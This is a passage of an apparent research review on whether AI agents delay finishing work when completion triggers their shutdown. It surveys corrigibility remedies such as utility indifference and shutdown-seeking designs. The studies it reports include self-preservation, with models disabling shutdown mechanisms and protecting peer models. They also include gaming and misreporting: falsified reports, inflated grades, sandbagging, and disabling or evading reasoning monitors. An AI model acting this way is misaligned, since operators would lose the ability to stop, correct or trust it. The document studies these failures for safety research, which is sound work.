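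The next step of the job would have ended the run, and the model usually did something else. Its other actions included trying to submit early and saving its results, which are consistent with trying to finish the task, so the 7% figure isn't clear evidence of stalling. When the forewarned model failed to comply, its written reasoning always mentioned completing the task or keeping its progress.

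The last version comes closest to completion-triggered shutdown. The model had already submitted its answers and had no task left to protect, so its only possible reason to refuse was a preference for continuing to run. It never refused in 1,000 runs, so the true refusal rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.3%. However, the model learned of the shutdown only after submitting, so it could not have delayed submission to avoid it. The task was also short and easy, the request to shut down was explicit, and no further work was waiting. In terms of the stopping model, the agent had already collected B, and r was close to zero unless the agent valued running for its own sake. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it knew from the start that submission would end its run and had something to gain by continuing.

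One commenter on the write-up argued that ambiguous instructions are the wrong explanation. The commenter thought it more likely that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal but gives explicit instructions more weight. If so, better instructions might fix one situation without stopping the same reasoning in others. A respondent from the DeepMind side distinguished narrow self-preservation, where a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing a particular task, from general self-preservation, where training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The respondent held that narrow reasoning and instruction-following fully explain the results, which are therefore no evidence of the general kind. The commenter considered the distinction unimportant, because a model that concludes anew in each session that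 survival is useful would be about as dangerous. Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether developers can reliably control a model's goals through instructions.

Completion-triggered shutdown would separate the two kinds, because only the general kind gives a model a reason to stall.

### False results instead of unfinished work

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes office scenarios in which a model that does its job properly causes a different model to be shut down, a consequence it might want to avoid. One model either grades the other's performance or manages the server that holds the other's files, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In one scenario, the grader reviews a year of company accounts and awards a grade from A to C. The accounts show steady losses, so the guidelines call for a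 C, which triggers the other model's shutdown.

All seven models tested sometimes protected another model, though their instructions didn't ask them to. They raised its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism, or moved its files to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good cooperation with the other model. Most models still handed in a result, but it was false. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to leaving the task unfinished. It openly refused work that would lead to the shutdown and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An operator would notice such a refusal much sooner than a quiet delay.

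*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five models and 50 runs per condition, mostly confirmed the direction of these effects but not always their size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results from the published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, so the 99.7% shouldn't be taken as a stable property of the model.

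The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI. A general reluctance to cause harm could explain this just as well as loyalty between machines, and neither would give the coding agent a reason to delay its own shutdown.

Potter and colleagues tested something closer to that situation, in which the model itself faced shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in about 1% of trials when no other model was present and 31% when one was. The 1% figure is more relevant to the coding agent, which works alone. Even in those trials, the model tampered with the mechanism rather than delaying its work.

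In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had each model manage a company's accounts, calculate the annual profit and report it to the board. They told the model that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made profits in the first two years and losses in the next three. Every report for the profitable years was accurate. For the final year, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3 did so in two of five.

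Every run produced either an accurate or a false report, so no model avoided dismissal by leaving a report unfinished. But dismissal depended on the profit the model reported, so withholding the report might not have helped. A coding agent that shuts down only after correct work has a similar incentive to submit a faulty patch, which would look more like an honest failure than a late submission would.

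Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". In tests by Meinke and colleagues (2024), some models scored lower than they could have after learning that a high score would lead developers to remove the tested ability or keep the model out of use. Like the coding agent, these models faced an unwanted consequence for good work. However, a high score would not have ended the run, and the models may have been protecting an ability or their chance of future use rather than their running time. Later research on self-preservation has mostly studied other behavior. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies of the subject and finds that both put models in acute crises and neither tests whether models hide what they can do.

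### A goal across lethal ground

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents move around a grid and gather energy. Agents that run out of energy die and disappear from the simulation. In one test, the researchers instructed an agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The route either was safe or crossed a poison zone, and they warned that anyone who stepped on the poison would soon die.

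On the safe route, every model complied in all trials except GPT-4o-mini, which complied in half. On the poisoned route, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in 33.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83.3%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been six trials per model, in which case 33.3% means two trials. GPT-4o-mini's drop is especially hard to interpret because the model often failed even on the safe route.

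Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival above the task. But the agents that turned back may have done so simply because they couldn't collect the treasure if they died on the way. The three models that always complied advanced about 7 steps on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. Like Russell's coffee robot, an agent that cared only about the treasure would then have had good reason to avoid the poison. The coding agent doesn't have this reason to hold back, because its shutdown comes after the repair.

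The test would be much closer to completion-triggered shutdown if the route were safe and picking up the treasure killed the agent. Death would then no longer prevent the agent from reaching its goal, so turning back could only be a way of avoiding death.

### One last answer

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for small, ordinary-looking training datasets that change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They looked for eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown, which they measured with 80 prompts. Ten of these combine a small request with news of a shutdown, and in some the shutdown comes after the task. One asks for an easy risotto recipe and adds that the IT department will deactivate the model right after its reply. Another asks for a home workout and mentions a decommissioning script that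 will run after the next answer.

A second model scored each reply's resistance to shutdown from 0 to 1. Before the extra training, the small model used in the search averaged below 0.06 across all 80 prompts. Ye and colleagues found more than 500 datasets, each with roughly 150 examples, that raised this score. Many datasets aimed at other behaviours raised it too. Of 64 datasets chosen to cover all eight behaviours, 67% increased resistance. Ye and colleagues suspect that the training made the model more willing to engage with questions about its own shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, the higher scores need not reflect a new wish to survive.

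These scores can't show whether a model withheld its last answer. They combine all 80 prompts, and most of the other 70 don't give the model a task to leave unfinished. The scoring rules also cover pleading, bargaining and similar objections, so a reply that simply refuses, wanders off topic or asks a neutral question about arrangements scores 0, the same as a complete answer. A model could therefore respond to the workout request by asking about available space, to get another turn, without being scored as resistant. Rescoring the replies to those ten prompts for whether they contain the requested answer would be a simple first test for stalling.

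Longer conversations give a model more chances to put off a task. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. In one conversation, the model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asked it for a short incident note. The model recommended keeping itself available throughout the migration, even though the user had said they didn't want a pitch. The judge rated this as clear self-advocacy but not as refusal or deception, though it was at least a distraction from the note.

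### What else looks like stalling

Coding agents often continue long after their work is correct, even when nobody has mentioned a shutdown. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured this by saving an agent's patch after every step and later running each version through the benchmark's official tests. The agents never saw the results. If a patch first passes at step F and the agent stops at step S, its termination lag is

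S − F.

If an agent's patch first passes at step 9 and the agent stops at step 19, the lag is 10 steps, or about 53% of the run.

On a standard set of software faults, the median lag in successful runs was 6 steps for GPT-6 Luna, 10 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 16 for Qwen3-Coder and 57 for Laguna-XS.2. Across the models that Cim and colleagues analysed in detail, checking took up 48–63% of the extra steps and exploring the code another 15–29%, although Laguna's logs alone might suggest stalling. The agents had reason to check, since they couldn't see the official tests and had to judge the patch on their own evidence. However, between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one because the agent went on editing.

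Submitting the work ended these runs, as it does for the coding agent in the running example, so some of the lag may have been stalling. The size of the lag isn't enough to show this, because models differ so much in their ordinary habits. Researchers need to find out whether a given model's lag grows when completion brings a shutdown.

Other kinds of delay are easier to identify from the log, such as a loop, in which an agent repeats itself without making progress. *WorldBench* (2026) marks an agent as stuck after five identical actions in a row, and records this separately from runs where the agent declares it has finished or reaches the step limit. Such rules miss an agent that varies its actions, so a better sign of a loop is that the agent repeats itself in the same way when it has nothing to gain from doing so.

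Agents can also misjudge what they have done or can still do. In *RobotWorld* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, Kimi K3 wrongly declared a sweeping task complete at step 861, then sent useless commands until the run reached its 1,000-step limit. On a different task, Claude Opus 5.5 decided that its last 35 steps were too few to hang a mug and spent them returning the robot's arm to its starting position. Both runs used up their steps without finishing the work, as a stalling agent's run might, but Kimi believed it had finished and Opus gave up because it didn't expect to succeed. Rerunning the Opus case with a higher step limit would show whether it could complete the task.

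Added work is harder to distinguish from stalling because it can be useful. An agent might tidy nearby code or write extra tests out of habit, or because it has read the request broadly. After their first correct patch, most models in the termination-lag study spent only 2–6% of their steps editing the program again, but Seed-OSS, which worked on harder tasks, spent 19%. Telling the agent exactly what to deliver, and that extra changes will count against it, would discourage honest additions, so a stalling agent would need another excuse, such as more checking.

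An agent's own statement that it has finished is of little help in any of these cases. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested different stopping rules on 288 records of unfinished or faulty work. A rule that relied on the agent's signal of completion wrongly accepted 252 of them. A program that traced every required claim back to recorded evidence accepted none of them and passed all 36 sound records. Researchers could use such a program to establish when the work was complete, then count the steps the agent took afterwards. When work is incomplete, the program's only verdict is to continue, so researchers couldn't tell from it whether the agent is unable or unwilling to finish.

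### An experiment that changes only the ending

A decisive experiment would give the same agent the same repairs, under the same step limit, and randomly assign what follows submission. The agent would learn this before it started work. There would be three endings:

1. The agent shuts down for good.
2. The agent receives another repair.
3. The session stays open, but no further work arrives.

Submission would be final in all three cases, so the agent would have equal reason to check its work first. The instructions would not include an order to accept shutdown or avoid delay, because Google DeepMind's results suggest that a direct order can hide a weaker preference.

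Different causes of delay should then produce different patterns:

| Cause of delay | Shutdown follows | Another repair follows | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the work | Usual delay | Usual or shorter | Usual delay |
| A loop or lack of ability | Usual delay | Usual delay | Usual delay |
| Wanting to do more repairs | Longer | Usual or shorter | Longer |
| Wanting to avoid more repairs | Usual delay | Longer | Usual delay |
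| Wanting to keep running | Longer | Usual delay | Usual delay |

An agent might spend less time checking when another repair is waiting because it has something better to do, so a difference between the first two endings would not be enough to establish stalling. Comparing shutdown with an open session without work is more informative, since neither gives the agent anything useful to do after it submits. But an idle language model performs no computation until a message arrives, so an agent that cared about being active might value an idle session hardly more than shutdown. It would then show the same pattern as an agent that wants more repairs.

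An agent could stall by delaying the correct patch, which would not show up in the termination lag, the number of steps between reaching that patch and submitting it. For example, an agent might usually reach a correct patch at step 9 and submit at step 19, but reach it at step 30 and submit at step 40 when shutdown follows. The lag would be 10 steps in both cases, although the second run would be more than twice as long. The experiment should therefore also record when the agent first reaches a correct patch, the total number of steps, and the share of runs in which it never submits correct work.

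Medians could hide occasional stalling. If one run in ten became 30 steps longer, the median would hardly move, while the mean would rise by 3 steps. Detecting rare failures to finish would take many runs. If the share of unfinished runs rose from 2% to 5%, researchers would need nearly 600 runs under each ending for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level.

The experiment should also include an agent that is likely to stall, such as a model trained to value its own operation. If even that agent finished promptly before a shutdown, the test would probably be too insensitive to detect stalling in ordinary models. The environment should also give agents a reason to keep running, such as other faulty programs they could repair during the same run. Otherwise, r might be close to zero, and the stopping model would predict a prompt finish for almost any agent.

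Existing software could run this experiment with modest changes. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares runs that end when the agent stops with runs in which the harness sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops too early. But that comparison also changes the agent's instructions, and the benchmark measures whether persistent agents break rules, not whether they delay. A test of stalling would need to keep the instructions identical except for the sentence that describes the ending.

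### Models that suspect a test

A model might interpret any mention of shutdown, even that one sentence, as a sign that researchers are testing it. In Google DeepMind's original setup, 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown warning was part of the real challenge. With advance warning, fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of them included such speculation. In the comments, a member of the team compared the model to an escape room player who hears that taking the key will end the game early. The player might reasonably conclude that the puzzle is to take the key without ending the game.

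A model that suspects it is being tested may resist shutdown more if it thinks it is solving a puzzle, or less if it thinks researchers are checking its obedience. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's tests, two agents faced starvation and could attack each other for energy. Adding one sentence that described the situation as a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%.

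This matters for the three endings because only one of them mentions shutdown. If agents took longer under that ending, they might be stalling, or they might be investigating what looks like a trick. It would help to describe the shutdown in routine language, for example by stating in the harness's documentation that the process exits after submission, as it does for much ordinary software. The model might then overlook the sentence, so researchers would have to check in separate runs that it had understood it would be shut down. They could also add an ending that is equally unusual but harmless to the agent, such as an announcement that the office will close after submission. If that ending delayed submission just as much, the shutdown itself would probably not be the cause.

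Potter and colleagues repeated part of their experiment in two harnesses that companies use for everyday work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved the other model's files. Using real software removed some signs of a test, but not all, because the company and the threatened model were fictional.

### Why a model's explanation is not enough

When asked why it delayed a task, a model may give an explanation that depends on who it thinks will read it. Lu and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios, each with a choice between accepting shutdown and surviving by harmful means. They asked for one answer that users would see and an "inner" one that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose survival in 0.9% of its visible answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%.

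The hidden answers aren't necessarily the honest ones. The instructions asked for a concealed thought alongside a public one, and a model could take that as a request to play a character with something to hide. The model wrote both answers on request, and neither shows what it would do in a real task. The same caution applies to the private notes in Potter's experiments, where models wrote about protecting their partners after being told that nobody would monitor the notes. Dawn Song, who led that research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved as they did.

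A better test is to vary the model's stake and see whether its choice changes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same decision twice, with identical performance figures. In one version the model is the system that may be replaced, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. A model that recommends keeping the existing system in the first case and replacing it in the second has favoured itself both times, whatever reasons it gives. The three endings would apply this method to actions instead of recommendations.

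Even a clear difference in behaviour would not fully reveal the agent's motive. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that values continuing for its own sake can act just like one that values it as a means to something else, and proposes looking for the difference in the agent's internal states. A fourth ending, in which the agent shuts down and a fresh copy takes over the remaining repairs, could also help distinguish an agent that only wants the repairs done from one that wants to keep running.

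## Would compensating an agent for its lost future make it finish?

Raising the reward for finishing stops an agent from stalling only if the agent isn't too patient. Utility indifference instead bases the compensation on what the agent itself expects to lose by shutting down. The compensation then rises with the agent's patience and makes shutting down worth as much to the agent as continuing to run.

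*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator who will destroy the AI if it turns against people. If the AI values the explosion less than carrying on, it has a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed adjusting the value it places on the explosion to equal the value it places on carrying on, so that it gains nothing by interfering. Its designers don't need to understand its goals, because they calculate the adjustment from the AI's own valuations.

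### How the correction works

Soares and colleagues studied a version of this method in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, someone presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent takes a last action. Its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does.

U_N is the normal utility function, which scores how well the agent does its work. U_S is the shutdown utility function, which scores how well it shuts down. The correction term f(a) is a number that depends only on the agent's first action:

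f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E is an expected value, and the bar means "given that". The correction, f(a), is the value the agent would expect from normal work if it took action a and nobody pressed the button, minus the value it would expect from shutting down if it took a and somebody pressed it. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it does best to shut down properly.

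After a press, the agent expects E[U_S | press; a] from shutting down, plus the compensation f(a). The two shutdown terms cancel and leave E[U_N | no press; a], which is also what it expects if nobody presses the button. The chance of a press therefore drops out of the calculation, and the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, even when it knows that a press is likely.

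For example, suppose continuing to run is worth 20 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed. The agent can block the button, but doing so subtracts 1 from its total. Without the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 19. With a correction of 20, leaving it alone is worth 20 whether or not the button is pressed, while blocking it is still worth 19.

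The correction has to be about the right size. Otherwise, as Thornley's first theorem implies, the agent tries to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants the button pressed but can't reach it might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

### Compensation in the stopping model

The coding agent with B = 10, r = 1 and g = 0.95 gets 10 by submitting its finished patch and 20 by never submitting it. Suppose its designers add compensation C = 20, the value of the running it gives up. Submitting is now worth 30, and never submitting is still worth 20. (Kostrikov and colleagues' repair, which counts from the step after finishing, would give 19 instead. That changes none of the agent's choices here.)

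The compensation C only has to exceed 10, not the full 20, because submitting now is worth 10 + C and never submitting is worth 20. Waiting one step before submitting is worth 1 + 0.95(10 + C), which is also less than submitting now when C is above 10.

Too much compensation can cause a different problem if the agent receives it for merely claiming to be finished. A false claim earns C without B. An agent that still has n steps of honest work to do can instead expect

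20 + 0.95ⁿ(C − 10),

assuming that it collects r at every step while it works. With C = 25, a false claim is worth 25, which is more than honest work if the repair needs 22 steps or more. With C = 20, a false claim is worth 20 and honest work is always worth slightly more.

| Compensation | Submit finished patch now | Wait one step, then submit | Never submit | Claim falsely now | Do an honest 30-step repair |
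|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.5 | 20 | 0 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 30 | 29.5 | 20 | 20 | 22.1 |
| 25 | 35 | 34.3 | 20 | 25 | 23.2 |

Any compensation above 10 and up to 20 therefore prevents both stalling and false claims, which gives the designers a fair margin for error. That margin depends on the assumption about r. If the agent gets no reward while it works, an honest repair at C = 20 is worth only 30 × 0.95ⁿ, and a false claim is worth more once n reaches eight. Compensating the agent only for work that a separate scorer has accepted would remove the reward for false claims, provided the agent can't fool the scorer.

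### Which loss does the compensation cover?

The calculation above assumed that the agent loses 20 by submitting. Soares and colleagues' correction term compares two versions of the same action, one followed by shutdown and one not. For the coding agent, these are "submit and shut down" and "submit and keep running".

This comparison works well if r stands for later repairs. An agent that submitted and kept running could repair other programs, so it loses 20 when it is shut down, and the correction gives it 20. But suppose r is a point for each test that the agent runs on its unfinished repair. After submission there is nothing left to test, so the agent would earn no more points even if it kept running. It loses the 20 by submitting, and shutdown takes nothing more from it. The correction therefore adds nothing to B, and the agent stalls as before. Designers could compensate it for the lost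 points too, but it would be simpler to stop rewarding unnecessary tests.

The comparison is also undefined if submission always causes shutdown. "Submit and keep running" then has probability zero, and calculating an expected value given an impossible event involves dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned that an AI could make this error if it worked out in advance that one outcome of the triggering event was impossible, so he preferred a trigger that the AI can't predict, such as a quantum measurement. The operator of the coding agent could keep it running after one submission in a hundred, chosen at random, which would give "submit and keep running" a definite value.

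The result also depends on when the designers measure the loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the compensation equals the value the agent expects once it reaches the point where someone can press the button. The agent may still avoid reaching that point. Suppose the coding agent must give up its access to other programs before it can submit, and this cuts the value of running on from 20 to 5. Compensation measured at submission would then be 5, so finishing would be worth about 15, less than the 20 the agent expects if it keeps its access and stalls. The paper suggests setting the compensation to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, which here is 20.

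### No reason to keep the off switch working

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to make sure the button works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but it leaves out the safe stop if doing so improves its normal work by any amount, however badly U_S scores the result. It does this because the correction makes up for the poor shutdown and also credits the agent with the improvement in its normal work.

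The coding agent might similarly start a helper program that speeds up the repair but keeps running after the agent submits the patch. The agent would have no incentive to outlive its task, but it also wouldn't take an extra step to stop the helper. The operator would get the patch on time but would be left with an unwanted program running.

Soares and colleagues consider this fault hard to fix because it follows from requiring the agent to act exactly like a normal one until someone presses the button. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids the fault, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so may take bad gambles.

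### Managing the news

The correction can also give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, because the agent acts as if it could prevent bad news by arranging to be off when the news arrives.

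For the coding agent, submitting a patch plays the role of the shutdown button. Suppose a patch has an even chance of passing a final test and is worth nothing if it fails. The agent could write a script that submits the patch immediately if it fails. Only runs where the patch passed would then continue, so the agent would expect its compensation for submitting a failed patch to equal the value of those runs. It would hand in its worst work first, which is no more useful to the company than stalling.

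Armstrong's unpredictable trigger prevents this because the agent can't link a quantum measurement to good or bad news. An agent that decides when to submit can easily link its submission to such news. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its expected probability. Submission is highly riggable by that definition.

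One of their methods replaces a riggable event with an unriggable one. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. The robot maximises its reward by giving everybody a wristband, which is worth 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. The method instead bases the drinks reward on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can't influence that, so it stops handing out extra wristbands.

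The operator of the coding agent could likewise end the run at the step by which a standard agent would have finished the repair. The time of submission would then not affect the length of the run, so an agent that values continuing to run would submit the patch as soon as it was ready and collect r until the cut-off. The agent would need no compensation for finishing, because finishing would no longer trigger shutdown. However, the operator would pay for idle time after a quick repair and, as with any deadline, would cut off some honest work.

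### Getting the estimate right, and keeping it

A fixed amount of compensation soon stops matching what the agent would lose by shutting down. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown, then wins the lottery and has much more to lose. If the coding agent found a second program to work on and r rose to 2, continuing to run would be worth 40. Submitting with C = 20 would still be worth only 30, so the agent would stall again.

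The correction therefore has to follow the agent's expectations as they change. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers should calculate it from the agent's own beliefs about the world, even where those are wrong. This makes sense because an agent stalls when it expects to gain by stalling, whether or not it is right. But Armstrong conceded that an AI would be much better than people at this calculation, and that delegating it to the AI could be dangerous.

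Even a correction based on an accurate estimate may not last. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction from its own reward. They suggest leaving a small part of the later reward uncancelled, which would give the agent a slight reason to keep the correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to being corrected as an unsolved problem.

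All this also assumes that designers can write a utility function into the agent, which nobody can do with a trained language model. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, expect that training an AI to have the precise balance utility indifference requires would be considerably harder than training it to want one simple thing.

### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a layer that designers could add to any utility-maximising agent. Its example is an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and subtracts 2 after that. Each electric car always adds 1. Unless the agent intervenes, the public will press the button after six time steps. At any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity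 to lobby for an earlier or later press.

In one set of simulations, Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the button press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 or less and for an earlier one when it was 2.5 or more. At exactly 2, it did not lobby, because a car earned the same reward before and after the press.

Holtman's layer has the agent calculate the balance itself when someone presses the button, so designers don't have to find this number in advance. Holtman credits the idea to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He proves that the resulting agents satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' demands, including the one that utility indifference fails, in a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces. The agents also gain a reason to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman reports later finding a case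 where an agent meets every demand but is still less corrigible than people would want.

In the factory, the public controls the shutdown button, the agent can influence it only by lobbying, and finishing cars does not trigger a shutdown. If the coding agent treated its own submission as the button, the same kind of compensation should remove its reason to delay, as C does in the stopping model. But the compensation would have to cover whatever the agent loses by submitting, and the agent would be calculating it for an event it controls completely.

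### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a variant called causal indifference, which they credit to earlier work by Taylor. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)].

The word "do" means the agent imagines someone setting the shutdown request from outside, with everything else left as it was. The agent has to perform well whether or not a request arrives, but it ignores any influence it has over whether one does.

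This deals with both faults that Soares and colleagues found. The agent now has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the second term scores it on how well it would shut down. It also gains nothing from the coin-reading arm. If somebody sets the button to "not pressed" from outside, the coin still lands heads only half the time, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

Causal indifference also suits completion-triggered shutdown better than the original method. It avoids division by zero because the agent can imagine an outside intervention producing a result that its own action would make impossible. The agent values submitting its patch as if submission had no effect on whether a shutdown request arrives. If r comes from later repairs, submitting now is worth 30 with no request and waiting a step is worth 29.5, so the agent submits. If a request arrives, it shuts down.

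This works only if the designers treat the harness's stop signal as a request separate from the submission. If they treat shutdown as an effect of submitting, the agent will count it as a loss as usual. And if r comes from the open repair itself, the agent still loses 20 by finishing, and no change to the shutdown request can restore it.

Carey and Everitt identify two further gaps. A causally indifferent agent has no particular reason to keep people well informed, so an operator might not know that a shutdown is needed. An agent that obeys every request can also avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, the coding agent might leave the payments program unusable while it works, so no sensible operator would end the run. Carey and Everitt therefore add a requirement called caution, under which shutting the agent down should never leave people worse off on average than a neutral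 baseline.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes an agent's existing goal and builds a new one from it that accepts shutdown and other changes. The construction has three parts:

1. The agent can refuse, at no cost, any change that people send through designated channels. It then has no reason to go out of its way to stop them from sending one.
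2. The agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action. The reward is a prediction of how much that action would achieve in the long run, under the original goal, if the agent refused all changes. It gets the same reward if it accepts them, and it cares about no later rewards.
3. The agent receives a small bonus for accepting.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on the way to its target. A button away from the direct route disables such requests. Under the original goal, the agent scores highest by taking the direct route and refusing any request, and slightly lower by detouring to the button, because the detour takes time. The transformed goal gives the direct route the same high score whether the agent refuses or accepts, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. Since the bonus is for being willing to accept rather than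 for shutting down, the agent has no reason to provoke a request.

Whether this would make the coding agent finish depends on how its run ends. If the harness responds to a submission by sending a shutdown request that the agent could refuse, the agent predicts 30 for submitting and 29.5 for waiting a step, so it submits, accepts the request and shuts down. If the harness simply ends the process on submission, the agent has no request to refuse. It then predicts 10 for submitting and 20 for holding back, so it stalls even though it cares only about its immediate reward. This happens because the transformation preserves everything else the original goal favours, including stalling in this case.

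Hudson's theorems also apply only to agents that place no value on running for its own sake. Agents that have come to value it are the most likely to stall when no other work is waiting.

Hudson tested the method on small simulated worlds and on language models. In one simulation, an agent picked fruit and received a correction whenever it picked unripe fruit under supervision. Agents that got a large reward for being corrected often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after supervised unripe fruit. They had learned the behaviour that setting C too high would produce. Agents with the transformed goal behaved most as Hudson intended, though those with the large reward came close overall.

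In the language-model test, three models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor checked their reasoning and would shut them down before they could answer if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor and had the ordinary goal of passing the tests, they disabled it in 73.4% of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal, that fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise the reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in 92.2% of runs. The result is encouraging for mid-task shutdown, since a description in the prompt was enough to change the behaviour. But the shutdown came before the models could submit anything, so none of them had to choose between finishing the task and continuing to run.

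### Agents that want to be shut down

Designers could make the agent want to be shut down, rather than making it neutral about shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove once the AI has done its work. They suggest, for example, locking the shutdown button in a safe and offering the AI access in exchange for completed tasks.

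Valuing shutdown reverses an agent's incentive to stall. An agent that values shutdown at 10 and discounts the future loses value with every step it delays. Goldstein and Robinson add that such an agent is unlikely to keep checking its success forever, as the paperclip maker might, because it can't do anything more once it has shut down. It could still check its work before submitting it if a rejected submission would keep it running.

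But like an agent that loses a point at every step, it has an incentive to reach shutdown whether or not it makes the repair. At g = 0.95, a shutdown after forty steps of honest work is worth only about 1.3 to it now. If an empty patch also ends the run, submitting one immediately is worth 10. If only correct work ends the run, breaking into the harness within ten steps would be worth about 6. Goldstein and Robinson see this as partly an advantage, because an AI that learns to break out will use that ability to shut itself down, and its designers can then build better barriers and start again.

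The AI could also get around the barriers by making people angry enough to shut it down. A commenter on an online draft of Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* argued that, for most large tasks, this would be easier than doing the work. Threats would be especially awkward to handle, because the usual response to a dangerous AI is to switch it off, which would give this one what it wanted. In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown" for AIs that misbehave, in which people reduce their computing power until they can do very little but are not yet off. The draft also mentions giving the AI a "happy" shutdown to seek and a "sad" one to avoid.

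If the happy shutdown comes only after accepted work, the agent's goal is nearly the same as finishing the task. The arrangement would be about as reliable as the test used to accept the work. That may be good enough for the coding agent, because tests can check a software repair fairly well. It is less promising for work that people find hard to judge.

### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores instead of one. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task score has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, the best policy is always to propose an action and wait for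 a person to allow it or switch the agent off. Another theorem puts an upper limit on the chance of a violation over longer runs when the agent has learned the scores only approximately.

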